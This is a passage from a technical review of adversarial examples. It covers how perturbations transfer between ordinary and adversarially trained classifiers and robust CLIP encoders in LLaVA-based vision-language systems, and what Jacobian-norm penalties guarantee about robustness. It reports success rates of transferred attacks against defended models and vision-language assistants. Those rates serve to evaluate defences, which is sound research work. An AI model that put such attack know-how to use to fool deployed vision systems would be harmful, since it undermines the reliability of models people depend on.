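Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual perturbation budget of 16/255 makes transfer look stronger than it is. A perturbation that large may damage an image so badly that many models fail even if they share no weakness. The usual tests also count any wrong label as a success. Damage alone is less likely to produce the specific wrong label that a targeted attack requires.

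In their measurements on ordinary targets, transfer varied widely with the attack, the perturbation budget, whether the attack was targeted, and the surrogate. From an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255, OPS fooled other ordinary architectures 71.9% of the time. The rate fell to 14.3% at 4/255, and to 11.7% for a targeted version at 16/255. The surrogate mattered as much as the attack. Plain PGD at 16/255 averaged 6.2% from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 78.5% from a robust Swin-B.

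That last comparison partly undermines the argument. Both perturbations had the same budget, yet one worked on twelve times as many images as the other, so the pattern matters as well as the size. A robust model seems to produce patterns that affect many networks. At 16/255 such a pattern may start to change what the picture shows, in which case a different answer is not clearly a mistake. A test with human viewers would settle this, but neither this team nor Awad and colleagues report one.

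The effect of the budget on robust targets is clearer. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues repeated the test among their four robust models with four times the budget, at 16/255, the average transferred success rate of PGD rose from 5.8% to 37.2%. White-box rates rose to between 63% and 95%, and the normalised rate rose from 18% to about 43%, so dividing by white-box success does not make results at different budgets comparable. The effect of the budget explains much of what Awad and colleagues found, though their models were also weaker and their attack was built for transfer.

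The paper's average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255 was measured against purification methods, which are meant to clean an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. Every defence in this experiment passed its output to the same ResNet-50, so the figure does not measure transfer between adversarially trained classifiers.

### Robust encoders in vision-language models

The same team tested systems that answer questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a small connecting network translates these for a language model, which writes the answer. The team kept the language model (LLaVA-1.5-7B) and the connecting network fixed and changed only the encoder, using the ordinary CLIP model and three robust encoders (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP).

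At 4/255, perturbations computed through CLIP fooled the systems with robust encoders on at most 0.6% of questions. Perturbations computed through one robust encoder fooled the systems with another on 6.0% to 11.8% of questions, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for white-box attacks. Attacks transferred between FARE and SimCLIP did almost as well as white-box ones, with normalised rates of 86% and 91%.

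Perturbations transfer far more among the three encoders than among the robust classifiers, and shared robustness is probably not the whole reason. The encoders have the same architecture and were all made by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP, without labels in the case of FARE and SimCLIP. Their shared origin is not a sufficient explanation either, because perturbations computed on CLIP hardly transfer to the robust encoders fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning the same network in similar ways may still leave similar weaknesses.

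At the larger budget of 16/255, perturbations from the robust encoders also became effective against CLIP, fooling it on 28% to 31% of questions, compared with 39.6% for the white-box attack. Some attacks transferred between robust encoders now did as well as white-box ones. Perturbations from TeCoA fooled the SimCLIP system on 34.8% of questions, slightly more than the white-box attack's 33.2%, and both attacks fooled the FARE system on 34.6%. Perturbations from CLIP still fooled the robust systems on less than 1% of questions.

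### A survey of 181 public models

The largest comparison is Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They collected 181 models that worked with all nine of their attacks and used 18 of them as surrogates. The defended models came from RobustBench and include some defences other than adversarial training. The attacks used the RobustBench leaderboard's budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which the defences were meant to handle.

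To choose defended surrogates, they ranked the defended models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and took the worst, the median and the best. The table gives average error rates over the nine attacks, with a range where the results differed among the three surrogates.

| Targets | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% |
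| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |

Attacks transferred best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both ordinary. Na and colleagues had already seen this for defended pairs, using iterative attacks on models trained with single-step attacks. The average also understates what a careful attacker could do. VNI-FGSM, an attack that corrects each gradient using others from nearby points, raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by 17.2 percentage points with the median defended surrogate. The best result with ordinary surrogates was 4.6 points. Fenaux and colleagues rightly conclude that most published evaluations of transfer attacks underestimate the danger to defended models, because they use only ordinary surrogates.

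Even so, 17.2 points is moderate, because defended CIFAR-10 models still classified about 71% of images correctly under the strongest transferred attack in the survey. On ImageNet, the same attack added 8.1 points. These averages cover 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets and 17 defended ImageNet targets, so they reflect the usual case better than a matrix of four models can.

Fenaux and colleagues tested whether more robust models make better surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack accuracy, drew one at random from each tenth of the list, and used each of the ten as a surrogate to attack all the other defended models with all nine attacks. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness does not matter much. With only ten surrogates, however, a correlation of 0.5 can easily arise by chance, and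 a real correlation of that size can easily be missed. The experiment therefore rules out a strong and consistent link, but not a moderate one.

The LGV attack continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before using it. With the best defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, LGV raised the error of ordinary models to 95.5%, while the other eight attacks stayed below 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's robustness and makes it resemble an ordinary model again. If so, the result fits the rule that attackers do better when the surrogate and target are the same type.

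They also study whether a defender should reveal that a model has a defence, the question their paper's title refers to. They treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate and the defender picks a target, each either an ordinary or a defended model. Secrecy can help the defender because the attacker cannot be sure of picking a surrogate that matches the target, but the gain is small. In 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, openness lowered the defender's accuracy by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and in the other seven it did not lower it.

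### A benchmark built on ordinary surrogates

The benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues measures transfer without robust surrogates. It compares more than a hundred transfer attacks at 16/255, most of them computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. Its adversarially trained target comes from Wong and colleagues' work on fast training, so it was trained on single-step attacks with a random start.

Nearly every untargeted attack gives this target an error rate between 38% and 51%. Plain FGSM reaches 40.0% and iterative FGSM 39.7%, and many later methods that do far better against ordinary networks stay within two or three points of them. Such similar rates across very different attacks suggest that the target already misclassified most of these images before the attack. The benchmark does not report removing such images, and error rates of around 36% on clean images are normal for adversarially trained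 ImageNet models, as the figures of Awad and colleagues show.

Two attacks clearly exceed this floor. OPS, which averages over many random transformations of the input, reaches 60.9%, and DRA reaches 70.8%. DRA first fine-tunes the surrogate, without adversarial examples, so that its gradients follow the direction in which an image becomes more or less typical of its class. Its success suggests that an ordinary network becomes a good surrogate for robust targets once its gradients point towards real differences between classes.

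All but one of the benchmark's targeted attacks succeeded against this target at most 0.3% of the time. The exception was again OPS, which succeeded 45.2% of the time.

### How the results fit together

These studies are consistent with one another. In all of them, attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates do little harm to adversarially trained targets, at least with the common attack methods. Attacks crafted on robust surrogates do more harm, and how much more depends mainly on how far the attack budget exceeds the training budget: a few percentage points at 4/255 on ImageNet, up to 17 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and a near-total loss of accuracy at 16/255 for models trained at 2/255.

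On ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues found robust surrogates slightly better than ordinary ones, while Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. The attack budget is again the most likely reason for the difference, since perturbations from robust networks become effective against ordinary ones mainly at 16/255. The training budget may also contribute. A model trained at 2/255 is closer to an ordinary model than one trained at 8/255 is, and may combine some advantages of ordinary and robust surrogates.

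These results justify the claim that a defender who tests a robust model only against ordinary surrogates will get too favourable a result, and that an attacker with a robust surrogate can recover part of what a white-box attacker could do, or nearly all of it when the two models are closely related. They don't support the broader claim that adversarial training fails against transferred perturbations. Single-step models could be weaker against transferred attacks than against white-box ones because their own gradients misled the white-box attacker, but among the four robust classifiers that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested, white-box PGD beat every transferred PGD attack at both 4/255 and 16/255. Transferred attacks did beat white-box attacks on the robust vision-language encoders at 16/255, but by at most 1.6 percentage points, and those encoders are closely related.

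### Aligned gradients

A first-order calculation shows what has to be true for a perturbation to transfer. Let gₛ be the surrogate's loss gradient at a picture and gₜ the target's. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the best linear attack on the surrogate moves the picture a distance ε along gₛ. The target's loss then rises by about

ε · ‖gₜ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack moves along gₜ instead and gains ε · ‖gₜ‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer. If the gradients are perpendicular, nothing survives.

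In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) identified the size of the target's gradients, their alignment with the surrogate's, and how much the surrogate's loss varies as among the main factors in transfer. Training that shrinks the target's gradient weakens white-box and transferred attacks in the same proportion, as far as the linear approximation holds, whereas training that only turns the gradient away from those of likely surrogates weakens transferred attacks but not white-box ones.

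Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, give a geometric version. They assume that a perturbation lowers a model's score for the correct class exactly when it points against that score's gradient. For two models whose gradients form an angle θ, the share of all directions that lower both scores is

(π − θ) / 2π

This is one half for identical gradients, one quarter for perpendicular ones and zero for opposite ones. Independently trained networks tend to have nearly perpendicular gradients, so their value is close to one quarter. The formula counts directions but ignores how far the scores fall, and a real attacker does not pick directions at random. Adam and Speciel also warn against treating their measure as one of robustness. Three copies of one well-defended network share every weakness, but they may still be harder to fool than three ordinary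 networks with different weaknesses. Adversarially trained models seem to be a milder case of this, sharing more of their weaknesses but having fewer overall.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured the alignment of loss gradients directly. They reduced each gradient to a map that marked each entry as positive, negative, or zero if its magnitude was below a fixed threshold. The cosine between two such maps was near zero for pairs of ordinary models and for mixed pairs, and positive for every pair of robust models. Higher similarity was associated with higher normalised transfer.

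But alignment at the clean picture cannot be the whole explanation. The maps of ordinary models hardly agreed, yet in the survey by Fenaux and colleagues ordinary surrogates raised the error of ordinary CIFAR-10 models from 6% to 77%. The attacks in that survey use gradients from more than one point, and many average them over nearby points or altered copies of the picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues list this averaging among the techniques that most reliably improve transfer. It probably cancels fine detail peculiar to the surrogate and leaves a component that other models share. The gradients of ordinary networks may therefore align over a neighbourhood of the picture even where they look unrelated at the picture itself.

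### Shared features and compact regions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation for the alignment between models. Images contain faint patterns, called non-robust features, that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses them fools several networks.

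Their main experiment supports this well. They perturbed pictures so that a network assigned each to another class, then relabelled each picture with that class, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. New networks trained on these pictures still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained information that generalises. Architectures that learned more from these pictures were also easier to fool with transferred attacks.

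Awad and colleagues extend the idea to robust models. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns. The features that remain, such as the shape of a head or a leg, are more likely to be common to all robust models, so a perturbation that disturbs them transfers. They support this with maps of which pixels influenced the decision. For a picture of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background.

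These maps illustrate the idea but do not test it. They also do not fit easily with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute transfer between ordinary networks to fragile patterns that the networks share, whereas Awad and colleagues describe the texture cues of ordinary networks as specific to each model. Both could be partly right, because in the tests of Awad and colleagues, attacks transfer strongly between ordinary networks with related architectures and less strongly between unrelated ones. DRA is better evidence that robust models share features, because deliberately changing the surrogate's gradients increases transfer to the robust target.

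Wang, Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why attacks transfer better from robust to ordinary models than in the other direction. A robust network is sensitive in a few compact regions, usually on the object itself, while an ordinary network is sensitive almost everywhere. A perturbation computed on the robust network is therefore concentrated where both networks are sensitive, whereas much of a perturbation computed on the ordinary network falls where the robust one does not respond.

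This is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the data. Swapping the surrogate and target leaves the cosine between their gradients unchanged but changes the length of the target's gradient. An ordinary target with long gradients is easier to fool with any perturbation, and that alone would produce an asymmetry. The sensitivity maps cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they use one fixed threshold for all models. A network with small gradients overall will show few sensitive pixels even if the relative pattern of its gradients is no more compact than in other networks. Loss gradients also shrink when a network is confident, so the maps depend on confidence too. Setting the threshold separately for each model, so that each map marks the same number of pixels, would help separate where the gradients are concentrated from how large they are.

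### What a survey cannot isolate

Robust surrogates are the better choice against robust targets across two datasets, many architectures and several attacks, so a single unusual model could not have produced this pattern. The cause is harder to identify because, besides adversarial training, robust models in public collections often share architectures, extra training data, starting weights and training recipes. Any of these could give them similar weaknesses.

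Awad and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, since each of their architectures has both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. But they downloaded the ordinary versions and trained the robust ones themselves, so the two groups differ in more than the use of adversarial examples. They trained the robust convolutional networks without data augmentation, for instance, and used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop.

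Identifying the cause would require an intervention, such as training pairs of models with equal white-box robustness while pushing their gradients together or apart, then measuring whether transfer changes with gradient alignment. Adam and Speciel describe a training penalty that pushes gradients apart, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend decoupling the gradients of future defences, but the surveys contain no such experiment on robust models.

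### Training against public surrogates

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) changes the training attack instead. It assumes that the attacker uses publicly available models as surrogates, and it trains the defended network on perturbations transferred from a small selection of them. This resembles Ensemble Adversarial Training, but the selection includes robust public models as well as ordinary ones, so training includes the kind of surrogates that the surveys found most dangerous.

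The evaluation of PubDef used 24 public models and 11 attacks. On ImageNet, PubDef kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Its clean accuracy was 78%, two points below an undefended network. Part of the 26-point gap under attack arises because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so the adversarially trained model starts from a lower level.

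Ordinary adversarial training is not the best defence under this threat model. It gives up some performance to protect against white-box attackers, which PubDef does not try to do. PubDef's advantage also depends on attackers using surrogates similar to the public ones.

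## What a Jacobian norm proves about distance to the decision boundary

PubDef relies on a guess about which surrogates an attacker will use. A defense doesn't need that guess if the decision boundary is farther from an image than the perturbation budget, which is what Liu and colleagues aim for by penalizing the Jacobian norm. However, the lower bound on the distance to the boundary depends on the margin as well as the norm, and it holds only as far as the network is linear around the image.

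### Linearised robustness

Suppose a network correctly assigns an image x to class t, and let mⱼ = zₜ − zⱼ be its margin over a rival class j. Write Jₜ and Jⱼ for the matching rows of the Jacobian. To first order,

mⱼ(x + δ) ≈ mⱼ(x) + (Jₜ − Jⱼ) · δ

Among all perturbations of ℓ2 length r, the one that points directly against Jₜ − Jⱼ lowers this margin most, by r · ‖Jₜ − Jⱼ‖. The margin therefore reaches zero at r = mⱼ / ‖Jₜ − Jⱼ‖. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer chooses the nearest rival, which gives

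ρ(x) = min over j ≠ t of mⱼ(x) / ‖Jₜ − Jⱼ‖

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, call this the linearised robustness at x. It treats the boundary between class t and each other class as flat, so that the region of class t becomes a polyhedron, and measures the distance from x to the nearest face. The attack in *DeepFool* (2015) moves towards that face, but because real boundaries are not flat, it then recomputes the gradients and repeats until the predicted class changes.

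Etmann and colleagues prove that ρ is the exact distance if the network is linear throughout a ball around x that reaches the boundary. Most image classifiers use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. This makes the classifiers piecewise linear, but the linear piece around an image usually ends well before the boundary.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connect this distance to the Jacobian norm. For any two rows,

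‖Jₜ − Jⱼ‖² = ‖Jₜ‖² + ‖Jⱼ‖² − 2 Jₜ · Jⱼ ≤ 2 (‖Jₜ‖² + ‖Jⱼ‖²) ≤ 2 ‖J‖²

The first inequality holds because −2 Jₜ · Jⱼ is never larger than ‖Jₜ‖² + ‖Jⱼ‖², and the second because ‖J‖² adds up the squared lengths of all the rows. Hence

ρ(x) ≥ (smallest margin) / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖)

Suppose a network has two input values and three classes, with logit gradients (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). The first class is correct and leads the second by a margin of 1 and the third by a margin of 2. The first and second gradients differ by (3, −4), which has length 5, so the boundary with the second class is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The first and third differ by (3, 0), which has length 3, so the boundary with the third class is 2/3 = 0.67 away. ρ is the smaller distance, 0.2. The Jacobian norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, which gives a lower bound of 1/(√2 · 5) = 0.141.

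The bound can be much looser than this. If all K rows of the Jacobian are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the bound is too small by a factor of √K, which is about 3 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand. The norm also includes changes that all the logits share. Adding (10, 0) to each of the three gradients leaves their differences and ρ unchanged, but raises the norm from 5 to 19.6 and lowers the bound to 0.036. So a large Jacobian norm does not prove that the boundary is close.

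### Pixel-wise budgets and image size

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best linear attack changes every value by the full amount r, as in FGSM, and lowers the margin by r times the sum of the absolute entries of Jₜ − Jⱼ. This sum is the ℓ1 norm, and it replaces the ℓ2 norm in the denominator:

ρ∞(x) = min over j ≠ t of mⱼ(x) / ‖Jₜ − Jⱼ‖₁

In the example, the ℓ1 norm of (3, −4) is 7, and the distance is 1/7 = 0.143.

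For a vector with d entries, the ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm, so the lower bound becomes the smallest margin divided by (√(2d) · ‖J‖). For the bound to reach a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the smallest margin must be about 2.5 times the Jacobian norm. For 224 × 224 ImageNet images, a budget of only 4/255 requires a ratio of 8.6.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that freshly initialised networks come close to the worst-case factor of √d. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its neuron, so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. Each entry of a logit's gradient then has a typical size proportional to 1/√d. The gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of its d absolute entries, is therefore proportional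 to √d, while its ℓ2 norm does not depend on d. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels leaves the Jacobian norm about the same but makes the gradients' ℓ1 norms seven times larger.

The proof assumes that every ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights, and that weights in different layers are independent. It does not cover residual connections, and training destroys the independence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore checked trained networks, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, while clean accuracy stayed the same. PGD training weakened this dependence on d, and strong PGD training removed it. Jacobian norms therefore can't be used to compare the ℓ∞ robustness of networks that take images of different sizes.

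### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the Jacobian norm by that constant but leaves the model's decisions, and therefore its decision boundary, unchanged. The table shows the example with three different constants.

| Logits multiplied by | Smallest margin | Probability of correct class | Jacobian norm | Length of loss gradient | Linearised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
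| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 5 | 1.40 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | 50 | 0.0023 | 0.2 |

Between the bottom row and the top row, the norm falls a hundredfold but the distance stays the same. The Jacobian norm therefore can't be used to judge robustness without the margin. Finlay and Oberman (2019) make the same objection in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, and give defensive distillation as a real example. One version of that defence raises the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits, so the derivatives and the gap between classes shrink together.

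Rescaling the logits can lower the sum of cross-entropy and the Jacobian penalty without changing the ratio of margin to norm. Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that the two terms together should increase this ratio, because cross-entropy rewards large margins. The terms do oppose each other in the example, where multiplying the logits by 0.1 raises the cross-entropy from 0.41 to 1.00 and cuts ‖J‖² from 25 to 0.25. But with the penalty of Hoffman and colleagues, (λ/2) · ‖J‖², this rescaling lowers the total whenever λ exceeds 0.048.

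In Jakubovitz and Giryes's MNIST experiment, the penalty cut the average Jacobian norm at clean images from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4. But the perturbation DeepFool needed, relative to the size of the image, grew only from 0.207 to 0.342, a factor of 1.7. Smaller margins would explain the difference, though curvature could also contribute.

The loss gradient weights the Jacobian's rows by the errors in the predicted probabilities, which shrink exponentially as the logits grow. It therefore nearly vanishes in the bottom row of the table, where the Jacobian norm is largest. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every entry of the loss gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. One of the attacks in AutoAttack avoids the problem by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and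 third-highest logits, which cancels the scale of the logits.

In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, Wu and Li (2024) compare loss-gradient and Jacobian penalties and mention that the loss-gradient penalty rewards overconfidence. A Jacobian penalty does not, but it rewards small logits, which also don't imply a greater distance to the decision boundary.

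### Curvature

Even the ratio of margin to gradient can mislead, because it assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. Suppose the margin over one rival is 1 and falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of distance. A linear extrapolation puts the boundary 10 units away. Now suppose the rate can increase by up to 20 for each unit travelled. At a distance r, the margin could be as low as

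1 − 0.1r − 10r²

which reaches zero at r = 0.31. The boundary may lie much further away than that, but 0.31 is all that these numbers guarantee.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive the general formula. With margin m, slope g and curvature at most ν, the guaranteed distance is

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νm/g²) − 1)

The proof covers the loss of a two-class network and assumes that the loss is quadratic near the image. The same algebra applies to a margin, and the resulting bound on distance is a true guarantee if the curvature limit ν holds everywhere within that distance.

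By the formula, penalising the slope is useful only when g² is not small compared with 2νm. In the example, g² is 0.01 and 2νm is 40, so reducing the slope from 0.1 to zero would raise the guaranteed distance only from 0.311 to 0.316. Halving the curvature would raise it to 0.437. A Jacobian penalty that had already made the gradient this small could barely improve the guarantee further unless it also reduced curvature. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) treats small gradients with high curvature as a case of gradient masking, because the network is robust only very close to the image.

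Real networks seem to be closer than one might hope to this worst case, in which the loss gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature and the loss therefore steepens fastest in the direction an attacker would choose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between the two directions for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It averaged 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Fine-tuning also greatly reduced the curvature, so the closer alignment did not make the network less robust.

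Jakubovitz and Giryes's MNIST measurements show how the norm can change between clean images and images perturbed by DeepFool. At clean images, the average norm was 0.140 for an ordinary network and 0.141 for an adversarially trained one. At perturbed images, it was 0.188 for the ordinary network and 0.143 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training barely changed the norm at clean images but kept it from growing much nearby, which a measurement at clean images alone would miss. The network trained with the Jacobian penalty had a far lower norm at both kinds of image, but its norm rose by about three quarters, from 0.0315 at clean images to 0.055 at perturbed ones.

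For ReLU networks, "curvature" needs some care. Inside each linear piece the second derivatives of the logits are exactly zero, and all the change in the gradient happens at the borders between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compare gradients a finite step apart. Finlay and Oberman avoid second derivatives altogether. They define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction within a distance ε of any image. If their loss is minus the smallest margin, no adversarial example exists within ε of x as long as

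(gradient norm) · ε + ω(ε) ≤ smallest margin

The gradient norm here is the dual of the attack norm, so it is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. A Jacobian penalty acts directly on the gradient term and can affect ω(ε) only indirectly. For all but the simplest networks, ω(ε) can only be estimated, so the inequality is more useful for understanding what robustness requires than for certifying any particular image.

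### Guarantees over a whole region

To turn a gradient into a guarantee, one has to bound it everywhere the attacker can go. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove that the answer cannot change within a distance

α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ t of mⱼ(x) / Gⱼ(R) }

where Gⱼ(R) is the largest value of ‖Jₜ(y) − Jⱼ(y)‖ at any point y within R of x. The proof adds up the change in the margin along the straight line from x to the perturbed image. No step of that line can lower the margin faster than Gⱼ(R), so the margin survives for at least mⱼ / Gⱼ(R). The choice of R involves a trade-off, because a small ball limits the guarantee to its own radius, while a large one may contain steeper gradients. The theorem holds for every ℓp budget with the matching dual norm.

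For a linear classifier, α equals ρ. In the curvature example, the slope could reach 0.1 + 20R at the edge of the ball, and the best choice of R gives α = 0.22. This is less than 0.31 because the theorem applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path.

The formulas for α and ρ differ only in where they evaluate the gradients, but whether there is a guarantee depends on that difference, because the derivatives at x don't limit the derivatives elsewhere. Jakubovitz and Giryes's informal argument for the penalty has this problem. It uses the mean value theorem to bound the change in the logits by a Jacobian norm, but that norm is taken at some unknown point between the clean and the perturbed image, while the penalty acts on the norm at the clean image.

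α is hard to use because Gⱼ(R) is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko bound Gⱼ(R) for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and note that the computation grows rapidly with depth. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) instead uses a global Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the logits can change anywhere. Replacing ‖J(x)‖ with L in the earlier bound guarantees that no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by √2 · L can change the predicted class.

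The bound is also very loose for ordinary networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute L by combining limits for the separate layers. In a network without special training, their L was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find anywhere. Using a global constant instead of a local one loosened the bound by only another factor of 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest perturbation found by DeepFool was a factor of 1.82. Most of the looseness therefore came from how they computed L. They deal with this by training the network to have a small L relative to its margins.

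*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) bounds the network's curvature everywhere and combines that bound with the network's values and gradients. On MNIST networks with two, three and four layers, the method found the provably nearest adversarial example for 44%, 23% and 20% of images, respectively. In its basic form it requires differentiable activations, and its guarantee becomes useless if the curvature bound is far above the true curvature.

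Sampling gradients around the image and estimating the largest one, as the CLEVER score does, takes less computation. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and shows that masked gradients make the score too high. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids the problem with confident predictions, and samples so many points that some will probably fall outside a small masked region. These features make CLEVER more informative than the Jacobian norm at a single point, but the reply concedes Goodfellow's objection by claiming only that the sampling will probably work.

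### How well the linear estimate works

Even without a guarantee, linearised robustness might still be a good estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. Etmann and colleagues found that it correlated highly with the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, a strong iterative method, on 1,000 validation images for an MNIST network and an ImageNet ResNet-50. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similarly close relation between the average loss gradient and vulnerability to PGD across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways.

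These results are encouraging, with some reservations. Etmann and colleagues trained all their networks with a penalty on the loss gradient, which seems to have made the ImageNet ones more linear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used attacks that changed each value by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over such short distances. Neither comparison tests the Jacobian norm alone, because linearised robustness also includes the margin.

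The main purpose of Etmann and colleagues was to explain why the gradients of robust networks look more like the pictures they come from. For a linear two-class score w · x, the distance to the boundary is

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. An image is far from the boundary when the gradient resembles it, and they call this quantity the alignment.

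The same relation holds for the linearised robustness of a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants added in each layer. Doubling the brightness of an image doubles every logit in such a network, so each margin equals (Jₜ − Jⱼ) · x and cannot exceed √2 · ‖J‖ · ‖x‖. Reducing the Jacobian norm far enough therefore also reduces the margins in these networks.

Bias terms add a constant β to each margin, so the alignment gives only an upper bound on ρ, with an error term of |β| / ‖Jₜ − Jⱼ‖. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness as the penalty on the loss gradient became stronger, but within a single network the two showed no visible relation across images. On MNIST, the two were closely related within a network, but median alignment stopped rising at high robustness. A gradient that looks like the image is therefore weak evidence that the network is robust at that image.

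### A generalisation theory for Jacobian penalties

A penalty acts only on training images, and robustness matters on new ones. Wu and Li try to close this gap by bounding the loss under attack. For an ℓ2 budget ε and the cross-entropy loss, their argument runs

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ L(x) + √2 · ε‖J‖ ≤ L(x) + ε/2 + ε‖J‖²

For ℓ∞ attacks, the corresponding bound is L(x) plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of J. Minimising the penalised loss should therefore also keep the loss under attack small.

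The derivation relies on an approximation, so the result is an upper bound only on a linear estimate of the attacked loss. The actual loss can exceed that estimate even for a perfectly linear network, because cross-entropy curves upwards. In the three-class example with ε = 0.2, the linear estimate is 0.69, while the perturbation that just reaches the boundary gives a loss of 0.79. The final bound of 5.5 holds here but is too loose to be informative. Wu and Li acknowledge that the penalty may be too strong and multiply it by an adjustable factor, which can turn the bound into a heuristic.

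The theorems bound how much the penalised loss can differ between training images and new ones. They assume a fully connected ReLU network that has no biases and in which no neuron's input is exactly zero. They also assume bounds on the inputs, the weights, the loss and the Jacobian norms, and that the set of networks training can reach is fixed in advance, although this set depends on the training data.

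The limits grow with the Jacobian norm and with √(P/n), where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The experiment in the same paper used a five-layer network with roughly 110,000 weights and 1,000 MNIST images, so √(P/n) is about 10. With these values, the theorem allows the average squared Jacobian norm on new images to be more than 300 times the limit assumed for the training images. The theory shows which quantities matter, but the guarantee is too loose to be numerically useful even for this small network.

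The measured results were much better than the bound. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the penalty reduced the squared Jacobian norm from 1,280 to 10.3 and raised test accuracy under 20-step PGD from 69.2% to 86.7%. A stronger penalty reduced the squared norm to 3.1 but raised accuracy only to 87.6%. Under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 88.7%. That budget is a tenth of the one Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, so the test favours a linear approximation.

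In larger networks, small norms on the training images may not carry over to new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, average gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and that this gap grew with image size. They measured loss gradients, which are small wherever a network is confidently right, so some of the gap may reflect greater confidence on the training images. Measuring the Jacobian and the margins separately on both sets would show how much of the gap comes from the network's sensitivity.

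## How Jacobian penalties are computed and what they cost

A Jacobian penalty that gives no useful robustness guarantee may still be worth using if it needs much less computation than adversarial training. Whether it does depends on the method used to compute the derivatives and on the form of adversarial training.

### A derivative of a derivative

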